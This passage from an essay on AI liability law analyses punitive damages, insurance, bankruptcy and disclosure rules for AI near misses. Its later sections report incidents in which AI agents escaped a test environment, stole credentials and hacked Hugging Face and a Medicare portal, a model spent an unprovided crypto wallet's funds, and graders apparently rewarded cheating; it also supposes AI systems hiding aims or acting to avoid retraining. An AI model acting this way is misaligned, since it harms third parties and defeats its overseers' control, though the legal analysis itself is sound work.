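- c is the share of the surviving amount that the plaintiffs can collect.
- d is a discount for delay. At an interest rate r and a delay of t years, it is 1/(1 + r)^t.

Victims who settle will probably get close to what a trial would have been worth, so the formula roughly covers settlements too. The delay runs from the accident to the judgment, on the assumption that interest makes up for the time spent on appeal.

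The table applies this to the running example, after the $100 million of harm has happened. The chances are assumptions, since no AI case of this kind has reached a verdict. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 30% of winning plaintiffs who asked for punitive damages were awarded them, which falls between the table's 10% and 50% chances. *Benavides* took more than six years from the crash to the verdict. Both scenarios in the table assume a state with no damage cap and a developer that can pay whatever it still owes after appeal.

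| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a suit that reaches a verdict (s) | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of liability (l) | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of a punitive finding (m) | 10% | 50% |
| Jury's punitive award (A) | $1 billion | $81 billion |
| Share surviving (v) | 10%, for a 1:1 ratio | 1.1%, for a 9:1 ratio |
| Share collectible (c) | 100% | 100% |
| Discount for delay (d) | 0.56 (six years at 10%) | 0.86 (three years at 5%) |
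| Expected punitive payout (E) | $1.1 million | $280 million |

The developer would expect to pay 0.35% of the $81 billion in expected uninsurable harm in the high case and about 0.001% in the low case. Under Virginia's $350,000 cap on punitive damages, the expected payment in the high case falls to about $109,000.

These figures apply once the accident has happened. Before the release, the developer should also multiply them by the chance of the accident. If that chance is 1 in 10, the developer expects to pay $28 million in the high case and $113,000 in the low one.

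Once the jury's award exceeds the constitutional limit, a larger award does not increase the amount owed after appeal. In the high case, that amount is $280 million whether the jury awards $900 million or $81 billion, so the share that survives falls as the award rises. Plaintiffs' lawyers would do better to prove more compensable harm, or to find evidence, such as an email, that an executive ignored a warning, than to persuade jurors to name a larger figure.

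Abolishing the limit would not be enough either. If the whole $81 billion survived in the high case, the expected payout would be $25 billion, because the developer would still have a good chance of escaping punitive damages and would pay any award only after a delay. To make the expected payout equal $81 billion, the jury would have to award about $260 billion. This calculation again uses the Polinsky-Shavell multiplier, this time for the chance of losing in court.

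Compensation faces fewer obstacles than punitive damages. With the same chances of suit and liability and the same delay, the developer expects to pay $11 million in compensation in the low case and $62 million in the high one. In the low case, therefore, punitive damages add only a tenth to what it would expect to pay under ordinary tort law.

Multiplying averages can also give an answer that is too low, because the same evidence can persuade a jury to punish a developer and judges to allow a higher ratio. Suppose half of all accidents leave damning evidence, with an 80% chance of a punitive finding and a surviving award of $900 million. The other half leave little such evidence, with a 10% chance and a surviving award of $100 million. Multiplying the average chance, 45%, by the average surviving award, $500 million, gives $225 million. The correct figure is $365 million, nearly all of it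 from accidents with damning evidence. A developer that knows its own emails would be damning in court should use the 80% chance and the $900 million award.

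## Can developers or their insurers pay?

No company could pay for a million deaths, but Weil's proposal only requires a developer to pay after a near miss. The richest developers could pay even an $81 billion award, but small developers and their insurers could not.

### Why a firm ignores losses it cannot pay

Steven Shavell analyzed the incentives of such firms in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose an accident has probability p and would do H dollars of harm, and the firm's assets are worth W. If the firm is liable for the accident, it expects to pay

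p × (the smaller of H and W)

Take a firm with $10 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident.

| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm to victims | Firm's expected payment | Firm's saving from halving the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $10 million | $5 million |
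| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million |

Once the harm exceeds $10 billion, any further harm costs the firm nothing. The firm still has some reason to make the accident less likely, but none to make it less severe. Reducing the harm from $1 trillion to $100 billion would spare victims an expected $900 million but save the firm nothing. This matters for AI because some obvious precautions, such as being able to shut a model down quickly, mainly limit how bad an accident gets. Punitive damages would not help after an accident this large, since compensation alone would take everything the firm has.

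Shavell also showed that these firms have little reason to buy liability insurance. Full cover for the $1 trillion accident would cost $1 billion at a fair price, but without insurance the firm expects to lose only $10 million.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, objects that this model counts only a firm's current assets. Owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits, so the owners of a highly valued startup have more to lose than the assets on its balance sheet. This is a good reason to expect firms to take more care than Shavell's formula predicts, but it doesn't help victims collect, because a startup's main assets are often its algorithms, its reputation and its staff, who could leave for a competitor after the verdict.

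### Does negligence do better?

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives a developer that could cause more damage than it can pay for more reason to be careful than strict liability does. The developer in his example has $500 billion, so under strict liability it expects to lose $5 billion whether it takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage or a more profitable 1% risk of causing $5 trillion.

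Suppose that, under a negligence rule, the developer thinks a jury would be 60% likely to find it careless after the safer release and 90% likely after the riskier one. Its expected payments are then $3 billion and $4.5 billion, so it will choose the safer release unless the riskier one would earn at least $1.5 billion more profit.

The developer therefore has some incentive to choose the safer release, but it is small compared with the harm at stake. The safer release reduces the expected harm to everyone else by $40 billion. Even if a jury were certain to excuse the safer release and condemn the riskier one, the developer would save only $5 billion. If the jury would condemn both, the developer would save nothing, and a jury might well condemn any release with a 1-in-100 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage.

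Ramakrishnan's second example, in a footnote, has a developer worth $5 billion and a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of harm. He does not give the totals, but they can be calculated from his figures.

| Safety program | Cost of program | Chance of catastrophe | Program plus expected harm | Program plus developer's expected payment under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
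| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive program. This is right for the advanced program if courts would accept it as reasonable care, because the developer could then spend $50 million and owe nothing, while the basic program costs it $60 million.

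But if courts require the comprehensive program, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability. The basic program would be cheaper even though a jury would find it negligent, so the stricter standard produces less safety. The developer would need at least $30 billion in assets for the comprehensive standard to be worth meeting, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability. Negligence therefore does better than strict liability only for developers in a fairly narrow range of wealth or where courts require less than the ideal. Uncertainty narrows the advantage further, because a developer that sees more than a 40% chance that a jury would find even the advanced program negligent goes back to the basic one.

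Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, but not under strict liability, a company's chief lawyer can tell executives that thorough testing might save the company from insolvency. This seems plausible, and the recklessness requirement for punitive damages gives lawyers a similar argument. Weil would remove that requirement, but the award he proposes falls as the risk falls, so a developer that could afford it would still save money by being careful.

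### Who could pay after a near miss?

In 2025 Trout asked which frontier developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, many startups could not, and Anthropic, with annualized revenue of about $2 billion, was a doubtful case. Anthropic has since become one of the richer developers. It has $131 billion on hand and took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a review of the company's filing for a stock market listing.

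OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November. The figures below for Alphabet and Meta come from their 2025 results, the last full year. The small developer is hypothetical.

| Developer | Resources | $900 million award | $81 billion award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127 billion in cash and securities, $132 billion annual profit | Two or three days' profit | Seven months' profit |
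| Meta | $82 billion in cash and securities, $60 billion annual profit | Five days' profit | 16 months' profit |
| Anthropic | $131 billion on hand | 0.7% of the money on hand | 62% of the money on hand |
| OpenAI | $10 billion quarterly revenue, losing money | Eight days' revenue | Two years' revenue |
| Small developer | $1 billion in total | Everything left after compensation | The same $900 million, 1.1% of the award |

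In the running example, a 9:1 limit would allow an award of at most $900 million, which would not threaten any of the four large companies. Anthropic has already agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books.

An award of $81 billion would hurt all of these developers. Anthropic could pay, but it has also committed to buying computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attaches a "$441 billion asterisk" to the company's finances. Anthropic would have $50 billion left after paying the award, and might have to raise more money or break some of its contracts. OpenAI would probably depend on its investors, who might put in more money or try to sell their stakes. Trout thinks a rush to sell could quickly force OpenAI into bankruptcy.

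For the largest developers, then, the main obstacle to an $81 billion award is the constitutional limit on the ratio.

A smaller developer's assets can limit what it pays more than the Constitution does. Suppose a startup worth $200 million caused the near miss. After paying $100 million in compensation, it would have $100 million left, or 11% of a $900 million award. Its expected punitive payout in the high case would fall from $280 million to about $31 million, and raising the constitutional limit would not change that figure. A foreign developer with no assets in the United States might pay even less, because some foreign courts refuse to enforce American punitive damages, as Japan's Supreme Court did in 1997.

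Trout doubts that money is the main problem even for startups. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, because they care more about the race for market share. This is a reason to doubt that reserves alone would make developers careful. But a company that keeps $80 billion in reserve still has the money, so the example is weaker evidence of how developers would respond to a serious chance of paying an $81 billion award.

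### How much insurance is there?

Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies have less than $20 billion of cover in total, and Weil's rough guess on AXRP was $10 billion. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, seem to be in the low billions, but a company can combine several. Even $20 billion would cover only a quarter of the $81.1 billion in compensation and punitive damages in the running example. According to Trout, US property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion to cover everything from hurricanes to car crashes. One $81 billion payment would use up about 7% of it.

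Developers appear to carry far less than $20 billion in insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person it spoke to put the figure much lower. Anthropic disclosed that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company also doubts that insurers have the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not cover the full copyright settlement and that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses). A serious accident could therefore bring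 claims from its business partners as well as from the victims.

The cover that developers do have mostly comes from policies that insurers wrote without AI in mind. Three kinds are the most relevant:

- Technology errors and omissions insurance might respond if a negligently built AI agent gave wrong information or made a bad financial transaction.
- Commercial general liability insurance might respond if an AI system inside a physical product injured someone.
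- Cyber insurance occasionally responds if an AI system created a security hole or made a data breach worse.

A policy that neither expressly includes nor excludes AI may still cover it, which insurers call silent cover. Courts tend to resolve ambiguities in favor of the policyholder, so a developer may have protection that its insurer never priced. But Trout considers it all but certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so several of the most discussed AI catastrophes would not be covered. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single underlying error, however many people sue. If one flaw caused all $100 million of harm in the running example and the limit was $50 million, the insurer would pay at most $50 million.

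Insurers are now removing some of this silent cover, as Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) document in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, issued exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, and any US insurer that uses its general liability forms can adopt them. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of policy, including errors and omissions. AIG, Great American and Cincinnati Financial are among the others that have filed AI exclusions. By November, Lucas (2026) was warning insurance brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that such exclusions were spreading and that most of their clients had not checked their cover. Allen (2026) treats the withdrawal as a threat to the AI industry's growth in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation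 and Adoption*.

Some insurers are moving the other way. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI risks with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a public position, they offered cover in 53% of cases, excluded the risk in 20% and left the matter unclear in the rest. These figures somewhat overstate the cover available, because they come largely from marketing material rather than contracts. The amounts offered are also small. One specialist, Armilla, offers up to $25 million, and another, AIUC, offers up to $50 million, which is half the compensation in the running example.

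A larger market would still have trouble with correlated losses. Insurers can cover houses against fire because the houses do not all burn down at once. But a flaw in one AI model could cause losses at thousands of insured companies at the same time. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. They still think companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on standards and data. Trout works for AIUC and several of his co-authors work for insurers or brokers, so they have an interest in being optimistic. Even they expect the worst AI risks to need arrangements such as industry pools or government cover.

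### May a developer insure against punitive damages?

In many states, including California, a company may not pass punitive damages on to an insurer. In *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999), an insurer declined to settle a claim within the policy's limit, and a jury then awarded $1 million in punitive damages against the insured company. The company argued that the insurer should pay because a settlement would have avoided the award, but the California Supreme Court held that the company had to bear the punishment for its own misconduct.

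New York and Illinois also forbid companies to insure against punitive damages for their own wrongdoing, while Delaware and Virginia allow it. Large companies have ways around the ban. Some policies include a clause that applies the law of whichever relevant state is most favorable to coverage, and insurers in Bermuda sell policies that specifically cover punitive damages. It is uncertain how well either would work for an award in the billions.

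The ban on insuring punitive damages makes sense for a company that can pay them. If Alphabet could insure a punitive award and its insurer could not tell how careful it was, the premium would stay the same whatever Alphabet did and the award would lose most of its deterrent effect, a problem economists call moral hazard.

If a company cannot pay, the ban on insuring punitive damages may weaken deterrence and leave victims with less. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a 1-in-100 chance of owing $20 billion in punitive damages. Uninsured, it can lose only the $1 billion it has, so its expected loss is $10 million, and a precaution that halves the chance saves it $5 million. If it had full insurance and the insurer could measure the risk accurately, the premium would be $200 million and the same precaution would save it $100 million. The victims would also receive the whole award.

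Lifting the ban would have little effect by itself, however. The developer would have to pay $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million, so it would not buy the policy unless the law required it to. The insurer would also need to judge how dangerous a new model is, which even the developer may not know.

The courts' reason for banning insurance of punitive damages also depends on the defendant's misconduct. If a state adopted Weil's proposal and awarded punitive damages without malice or recklessness, the award would work more like a charge for imposing a risk than a punishment. A court might then see less harm in letting an insurer pay it, but it would be better for the legislature to decide whether insurers can pay in the statute that adopts the proposal.

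### Shareholders, subsidiaries and bankruptcy

A company's shareholders ordinarily do not owe its debts. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote after the listing. If an award bankrupted Anthropic, the founders would lose the value of their shares but usually nothing else. (An executive who personally committed the wrong can be sued for it, but few individuals could pay much of a $900 million award.)

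The same principle protects a parent company from the debts of its subsidiaries. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), the defendant ran a taxi business through ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court refused to make him pay personally for an accident merely because the corporation that owned the cab had little money. Courts sometimes hold owners responsible, especially if they treated the company's money as their own or used the company to commit fraud. But a rich developer could put a risky project in a thinly funded subsidiary, and victims would then have to show either that the court should disregard the separation or that the parent was itself at fault.

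Separating the liability after an accident is harder. In October 2021, a few months after Johnson & Johnson paid the talc judgment in *Ingham*, it moved its remaining talc liabilities to a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. A federal appeals court threw out the filing in 2023 because the subsidiary was not in financial distress. Johnson & Johnson had promised to fund the subsidiary's liabilities up to about $61.5 billion. The company's second and third attempts at a bankruptcy settlement also failed.

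If an insolvent developer is liquidated, punitive damages are among the last claims paid. Under 11 U.S.C. 726(a)(4), ordinary creditors, including suppliers and people owed compensatory damages, must first be paid in full.

Suppose a developer has $2 billion. It owes its computing suppliers $1.5 billion, and it owes victims $100 million in compensation and $900 million in punitive damages. If punitive damages are paid last, $400 million is left for them, or 44% of the punitive award. If all the debts ranked equally, each creditor would get 80% of what it was owed, and the victims would collect $720 million in punitive damages.

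The rule that punitive damages rank below other creditors' claims in bankruptcy has a decent justification, since punishing a bankrupt company mostly punishes those creditors. The owners lose everything either way, so the rule does not directly change their incentives. But it gives lenders and suppliers less reason to ask how dangerous a developer's models are. If punitive damages ranked equally with their claims, lenders and suppliers would probably charge a reckless developer more or refuse to deal with it.

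Most large companies that go bankrupt reorganize under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code instead of closing down. A creditor who votes against the reorganization plan must still receive at least what a liquidation would have paid, but for punitive damages that amount may be zero. When A. H. Robins went bankrupt in the 1980s over injuries from its Dalkon Shield contraceptive, the court allowed no punitive damages.

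### Would the government step in?

Developers may also expect a government bailout, which could make them less careful. Economists call this effect charity hazard. If the owners of Ramakrishnan's developer think there is a 50% chance that the government would save the company and leave their stake intact, their expected loss under strict liability falls from $5 billion to $2.5 billion.

Within eleven days of the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed a law that gave airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The law also capped the airlines' total liability for the attacks, including punitive damages, at the amount of their insurance. A separate fund paid victims who gave up their right to sue. An AI developer could reasonably expect similar treatment after a catastrophe, particularly if much of the economy or the military depended on its models.

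Trout and colleagues argue that the government cannot credibly rule out rescues before a disaster happens, and that it is already the insurer of last resort, whether or not it wants to be. Officials can still promise not to rescue anyone. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested that the government might backstop the financing of AI chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, declared that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He reasoned that if one of the leading developers failed, others would take its place. That reasoning works for a company that runs out of money in ordinary times, but it is less reassuring for a disaster that frightens customers away from all of them at once.

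A rescue is less likely after a near miss, because the harm would be limited and a $900 million award would not endanger a major developer. An $81 billion award might, and the company could then make a strong case to Congress that a single jury was about to destroy a strategically important business over $100 million of actual damage. Congress would probably have to act before the judgment became final, but several years of appeals would give it plenty of time.

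## Will near misses reach a court before a catastrophe does?

Near-miss awards deter a developer only if it expects to face them. A failure has to happen while the harm is still small, and then somebody has to notice it, trace it to the developer and sue. If each of these four steps had a 50% chance of happening, only one dangerous release in 16 would lead to a lawsuit, and the award would have to be 16 times as large to make up for the 15 that didn't.

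### Will there be a warning?

Weil doesn't think his proposal needs many near misses. He said on AXRP that a dangerous system should have a high chance of producing one before it causes a catastrophe, and that even this one need not happen, because developers who expect to pay for near misses will work hard to prevent them. In the best case, nobody ever pays. Weil agreed with his interviewer, Daniel Filan, that ten cases would be much better than one, because some victims never sue and juries vary.

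The argument about expectations assumes that the rule is already law. A legislature could adopt it in advance. If judges have to adopt it, some developer must lose a case first, and until then other developers have little reason to expect the rule to apply to them.

A dangerous system might give itself away for several reasons. Its goal may be narrow, like that of the AI in the drug trial, and being caught after the study ended might not interfere with that goal. It may scam people for money while trying to seize power, then fail. Or it may act too early because its developer might otherwise retrain it and change its goals.

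Filan worried about a system that either behaves well or does something terrible and gets away with it. Weil conceded that some kinds of disaster may have no near misses, and that liability would then give developers too little reason to prevent those disasters. He suggested that even if one system gave no warning, a very similar one might, so a developer could not be sure of getting no warning. He would want other policies where developers can be confident that no warning will come.

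OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 support Weil on one kind of failure, in which an agent breaks rules to finish a task. Several agents did this long before any of them could do catastrophic damage. The incidents are weaker evidence about a system that hides its aims until it is powerful. They are no evidence about a terrorist using a model to make a pathogen, a case in which the first failure may be the catastrophe.

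Near misses also have to be fairly likely for a developer to be able to pay the right award. In the running example, that award is $81 billion divided by the chance of a near miss, so a developer with $500 billion could pay it only if the chance were at least 16%. If we leave out extinction, the expected uninsurable harm is $1 billion and a 0.2% chance is enough.

### Hiding the small failures

A developer can also make near misses rarer without making its system any safer. Weil admits this worries him. Suppose the developer with $500 billion has a 20% chance of a near miss. The right award is $405 billion, so it expects to pay $81 billion. It then adds a filter that catches most small deceptions but doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe.

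| Chance of a near miss | Punitive award needed | Developer's expected payment | Expected payment under a 9:1 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $405 billion | $81 billion | $180 million |
| 2% | $4.05 trillion | $10 billion | $18 million |
| 0.2% | $40.5 trillion | $1 billion | $1.8 million |

A filter that cuts the chance from 20% to 2% saves the developer $71 billion without changing the risk of catastrophe.

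Weil answers that his formula heavily weights elasticity, the link between a plaintiff's injury and the larger risk, so the developer would have most reason to prevent the failures that most resemble a catastrophe. But elasticity only determines how the plaintiffs share the total. It makes preventing deception more valuable to the developer, who benefits from either curing the problem or merely hiding it, and hiding it is probably cheaper.

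A court could instead measure elasticity by the cheapest precaution, which here is the filter. The elasticity would then be close to zero, so the developer would owe little or no punitive damages, because Weil intends them only for cases where preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. The developer would have no extra reason to install the filter, but it would also no longer pay for the large risk.

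Dividing by the expected compensable harm gives better protection. If the developer makes near misses ten times rarer, each award becomes ten times larger, so the developer saves nothing in punitive damages. This works until the award exceeds what the developer can pay, which in the table happens below a 16% chance, and it doesn't work at all under a 9:1 limit.

It may be hard to tell whether a company's response to a near miss fixes the underlying problem or only hides it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that after the agent incidents, OpenAI blocked models from using the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading of their behavior and extended its monitoring. The internet block should prevent most harm to outsiders at that stage, and therefore most lawsuits, but a model that cheats to finish a task might still cheat once customers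 are using it.

Better grading comes closer to fixing the problem. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks OpenAI's automated graders had probably rewarded cheating they failed to detect. By the same reasoning, a developer that penalized only the cheating it could see might end up with a model that cheats where nobody looks, even if the developer never intended to hide anything.

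### Who notices?

In the most serious of the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI revealed the hack in July. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) describes how the agents escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown security flaw, stole login credentials and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

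OpenAI then searched its records and found more. By mid-October it had published 19 cases. Most had happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. It had notified over 100 organizations by September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

One of them was Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in parliament:

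- On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later.

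The agency seems to have learned of the breach only from that email, 83 days later. If OpenAI had never looked, Australia might never have known it had anything to sue over.

This dependence on the developer is why Ramakrishnan is so disturbed that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. Developers have reason to hold back because their own reports can support punitive damages. He calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' safety work before anything goes wrong.

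Plaintiffs have already used OpenAI's disclosures against it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general cited the company's admissions about the Hugging Face hack in suits they filed in October. Iowa added a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Another developer might well decide to search its own records less thoroughly.

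OpenAI, however, published its cases while lawsuits were already pending against it. This is only weak evidence against Ramakrishnan's view, because the Hugging Face hack was already public, and a company in a scandal has reasons to be open that a company with an undiscovered breach does not.

Staying ignorant of a model's faults is also legally riskier than it looks. A careful developer would test its models, so failing to test can be negligent, and courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Hiding a breach from its victim may also amount to fraud. Courts generally do not let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove carelessness, because that would discourage repairs. But this rule usually does not protect the investigation that found the fault, and the record of that investigation is the document a developer would most like to avoid creating.

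### What developers must report

Disclosure laws can limit developers' choice about whether to reveal near misses. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

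New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Many near misses would fall outside SB 53 because it defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. If a developer loses control of a model, the incident counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer, the incident can count without injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach physically hurt nobody, and nobody has said that the agent deceived anyone at OpenAI, so the law probably did not require a report.

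Even if it had, the report would have gone to an office in California, not to the victim in Australia. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so someone who suspects that an AI system harmed her cannot get them through a public records request. She could demand the developer's records after suing, but she would first need to know enough to sue.

The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers or identifies an incident, so they give it no reason to look harder for one. The fines are also small compared with the damages a developer might avoid by staying quiet. In the high case worked out earlier, a developer expected to pay $280 million in punitive damages after a near miss. If silence could avoid that, a $1 million fine would not persuade it to report, although the risk of an employee telling the press might.

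### Whose system was it?

OpenAI could trace the Medicare breach because it had logs of what its own agent did. Tracing is harder when several companies have worked on a system. On AXRP, Filan asked Weil about a model that one company builds, a second adapts to a particular task and a third sells. Weil thought the victim might be able to sue all three. In most states, he said, the victim could collect full compensation from any company held liable, and that company could ask the others for their shares.

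Punitive damages would be harder for her to win, because courts assess them against each defendant for its own misconduct. She would have to show which of the three was reckless. The first company may have known the most about the catastrophic risk, while the third made the decision that injured her.

Sometimes nobody will know which model did the damage, for example if a criminal ran a copy he had downloaded and then deleted it. In a similar case, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug could not identify the manufacturer, and the California Supreme Court let them recover from drug companies in proportion to market share. But those companies had all made the drug from the same formula, whereas AI models differ in how dangerous they are, so a court would have little reason to hold a careful developer liable for a risk that a careless one took.

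### Suing over the Medicare breach

Services Australia would be the obvious plaintiff. Its loss is the cost of investigating the breach and securing the portal. OpenAI told the agency by email that it had no evidence that the agent had seen patient-level records or deleted data, so patients would struggle to show any injury. In US federal courts, people generally cannot sue for damages over a risk of harm that never materialized, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021).

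If the agency sued in California, product liability would probably not apply, because OpenAI had not sold the agent to anyone. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) notes that the breach happened during training, on an internal model without the safeguards of public products. Negligence claims often fail if the plaintiff has lost only money. Ramakrishnan wants courts to relax that restriction when an AI system's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, such as hacking. For a trespass claim, the agency would have to prove that the defendant had damaged a computer or impaired its functioning, as the California Supreme Court required in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003).

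California's computer crime statute looks more promising. It lets a computer's owner recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, and seek punitive damages for a willful violation if the owner proves malice, fraud or oppression. But the intruder must have acted knowingly, and OpenAI could argue that no human knew what the agent was doing. California's Assembly Bill 316 does not settle whether the AI's knowledge counts as the company's. It is also unclear whether the computer crime statute covers a server in Australia.

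Even if the agency overcame all of this and proved a loss of $1 million, a 9:1 limit would cap punitive damages at $9 million, about two hours of OpenAI's revenue. The 37:1 ratio that Posner allowed in the bedbug case would raise that to only $37 million.

A court might admit some evidence of how much worse the outcome could have been. The agency could argue that the agent might have exposed patient records and left the agency with a much larger bill, which a court may count as potential harm to the plaintiff. Under *Williams*, a jury could consider the risk of a wider catastrophe only in judging how blameworthy OpenAI was. Judges can exclude evidence that is more likely to inflame a jury than to inform it, and OpenAI would argue that a break-in at a statistics website has nothing to do with human extinction. A judge would probably let an expert explain what the episode showed about OpenAI's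 control of its models, but might well stop her from estimating the probability of human extinction.

None of this may ever be tested in court, because Australia has shown little interest in suing. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologizes and offers to help develop ways of handling such incidents. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the company constructive. His government set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A government that needs the developer's cooperation has good reasons not to sue it, and so do many companies that buy its models.

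### Suing over a cryptocurrency payment

Another case OpenAI published involved a more conventional loss. On June 26, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the wallet to pay for something it needed for a task. OpenAI discovered this in September. In its written reasoning, the model had considered whether it had permission and then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

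The wallet's owner could sue for conversion, the civil counterpart of theft, and ask for the money back. The reasoning log would be vivid evidence, but mainly of what the model had worked out. To get punitive damages, the owner would need evidence about OpenAI's managers, who apparently did not know what had happened until months later.

The larger obstacle is how little money is at stake. If the payment was $500, punitive damages at 9:1 would be $4,500. The owner could have lost at most what the wallet held. A model that will spend a stranger's money to finish an assignment might do much worse with better tools. This is roughly the sort of failure Weil wants to charge for, but the person entitled to sue has almost nothing to gain from proving it.

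### The suits over Hugging Face

The Hugging Face hack is the nearest thing so far to an AI near miss in a US court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest group, brought the first reported suit on September 29. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST claims to have lost work and resources by diverting them to respond to the incident. The claim has some precedent, because the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss in a 2023 case about a medical association.

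LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees switched off safeguards and set the agents tasks they could not solve as intended, causing the break-in knowingly or "in willful blindness". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports an allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were already out of control. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

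If LASST could prove all this, it would have good evidence of recklessness. But it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows court orders and the return of money but no damages, punitive or otherwise. It is asking the court to prohibit any further unauthorized access, as well as unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to Farrell, Bonta compares the company's conduct to a public nuisance and wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay penalties based on what it earned from the riskiest parts of its business. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out for problems that other developers share.

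The judge in either suit could hear about worse outcomes, because a court deciding whether to restrain a company has to consider what might happen if it doesn't. In LASST's case, the judge could hear testimony about catastrophic risk and still have no power to make OpenAI pay for that risk. Hugging Face has the stronger claim to punitive damages because it owned the computers, but if it pursued that claim, it would have to explain its own security to a jury.

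Law enforcers and advocacy groups may therefore be the most likely to bring near misses to court, and they generally seek remedies other than the awards Weil proposes. Their suits still put pressure on developers, but the penalty need not rise with the risk of extinction, so a developer has no particular reason to reduce that risk further than the court requires.

### The chatbot suits

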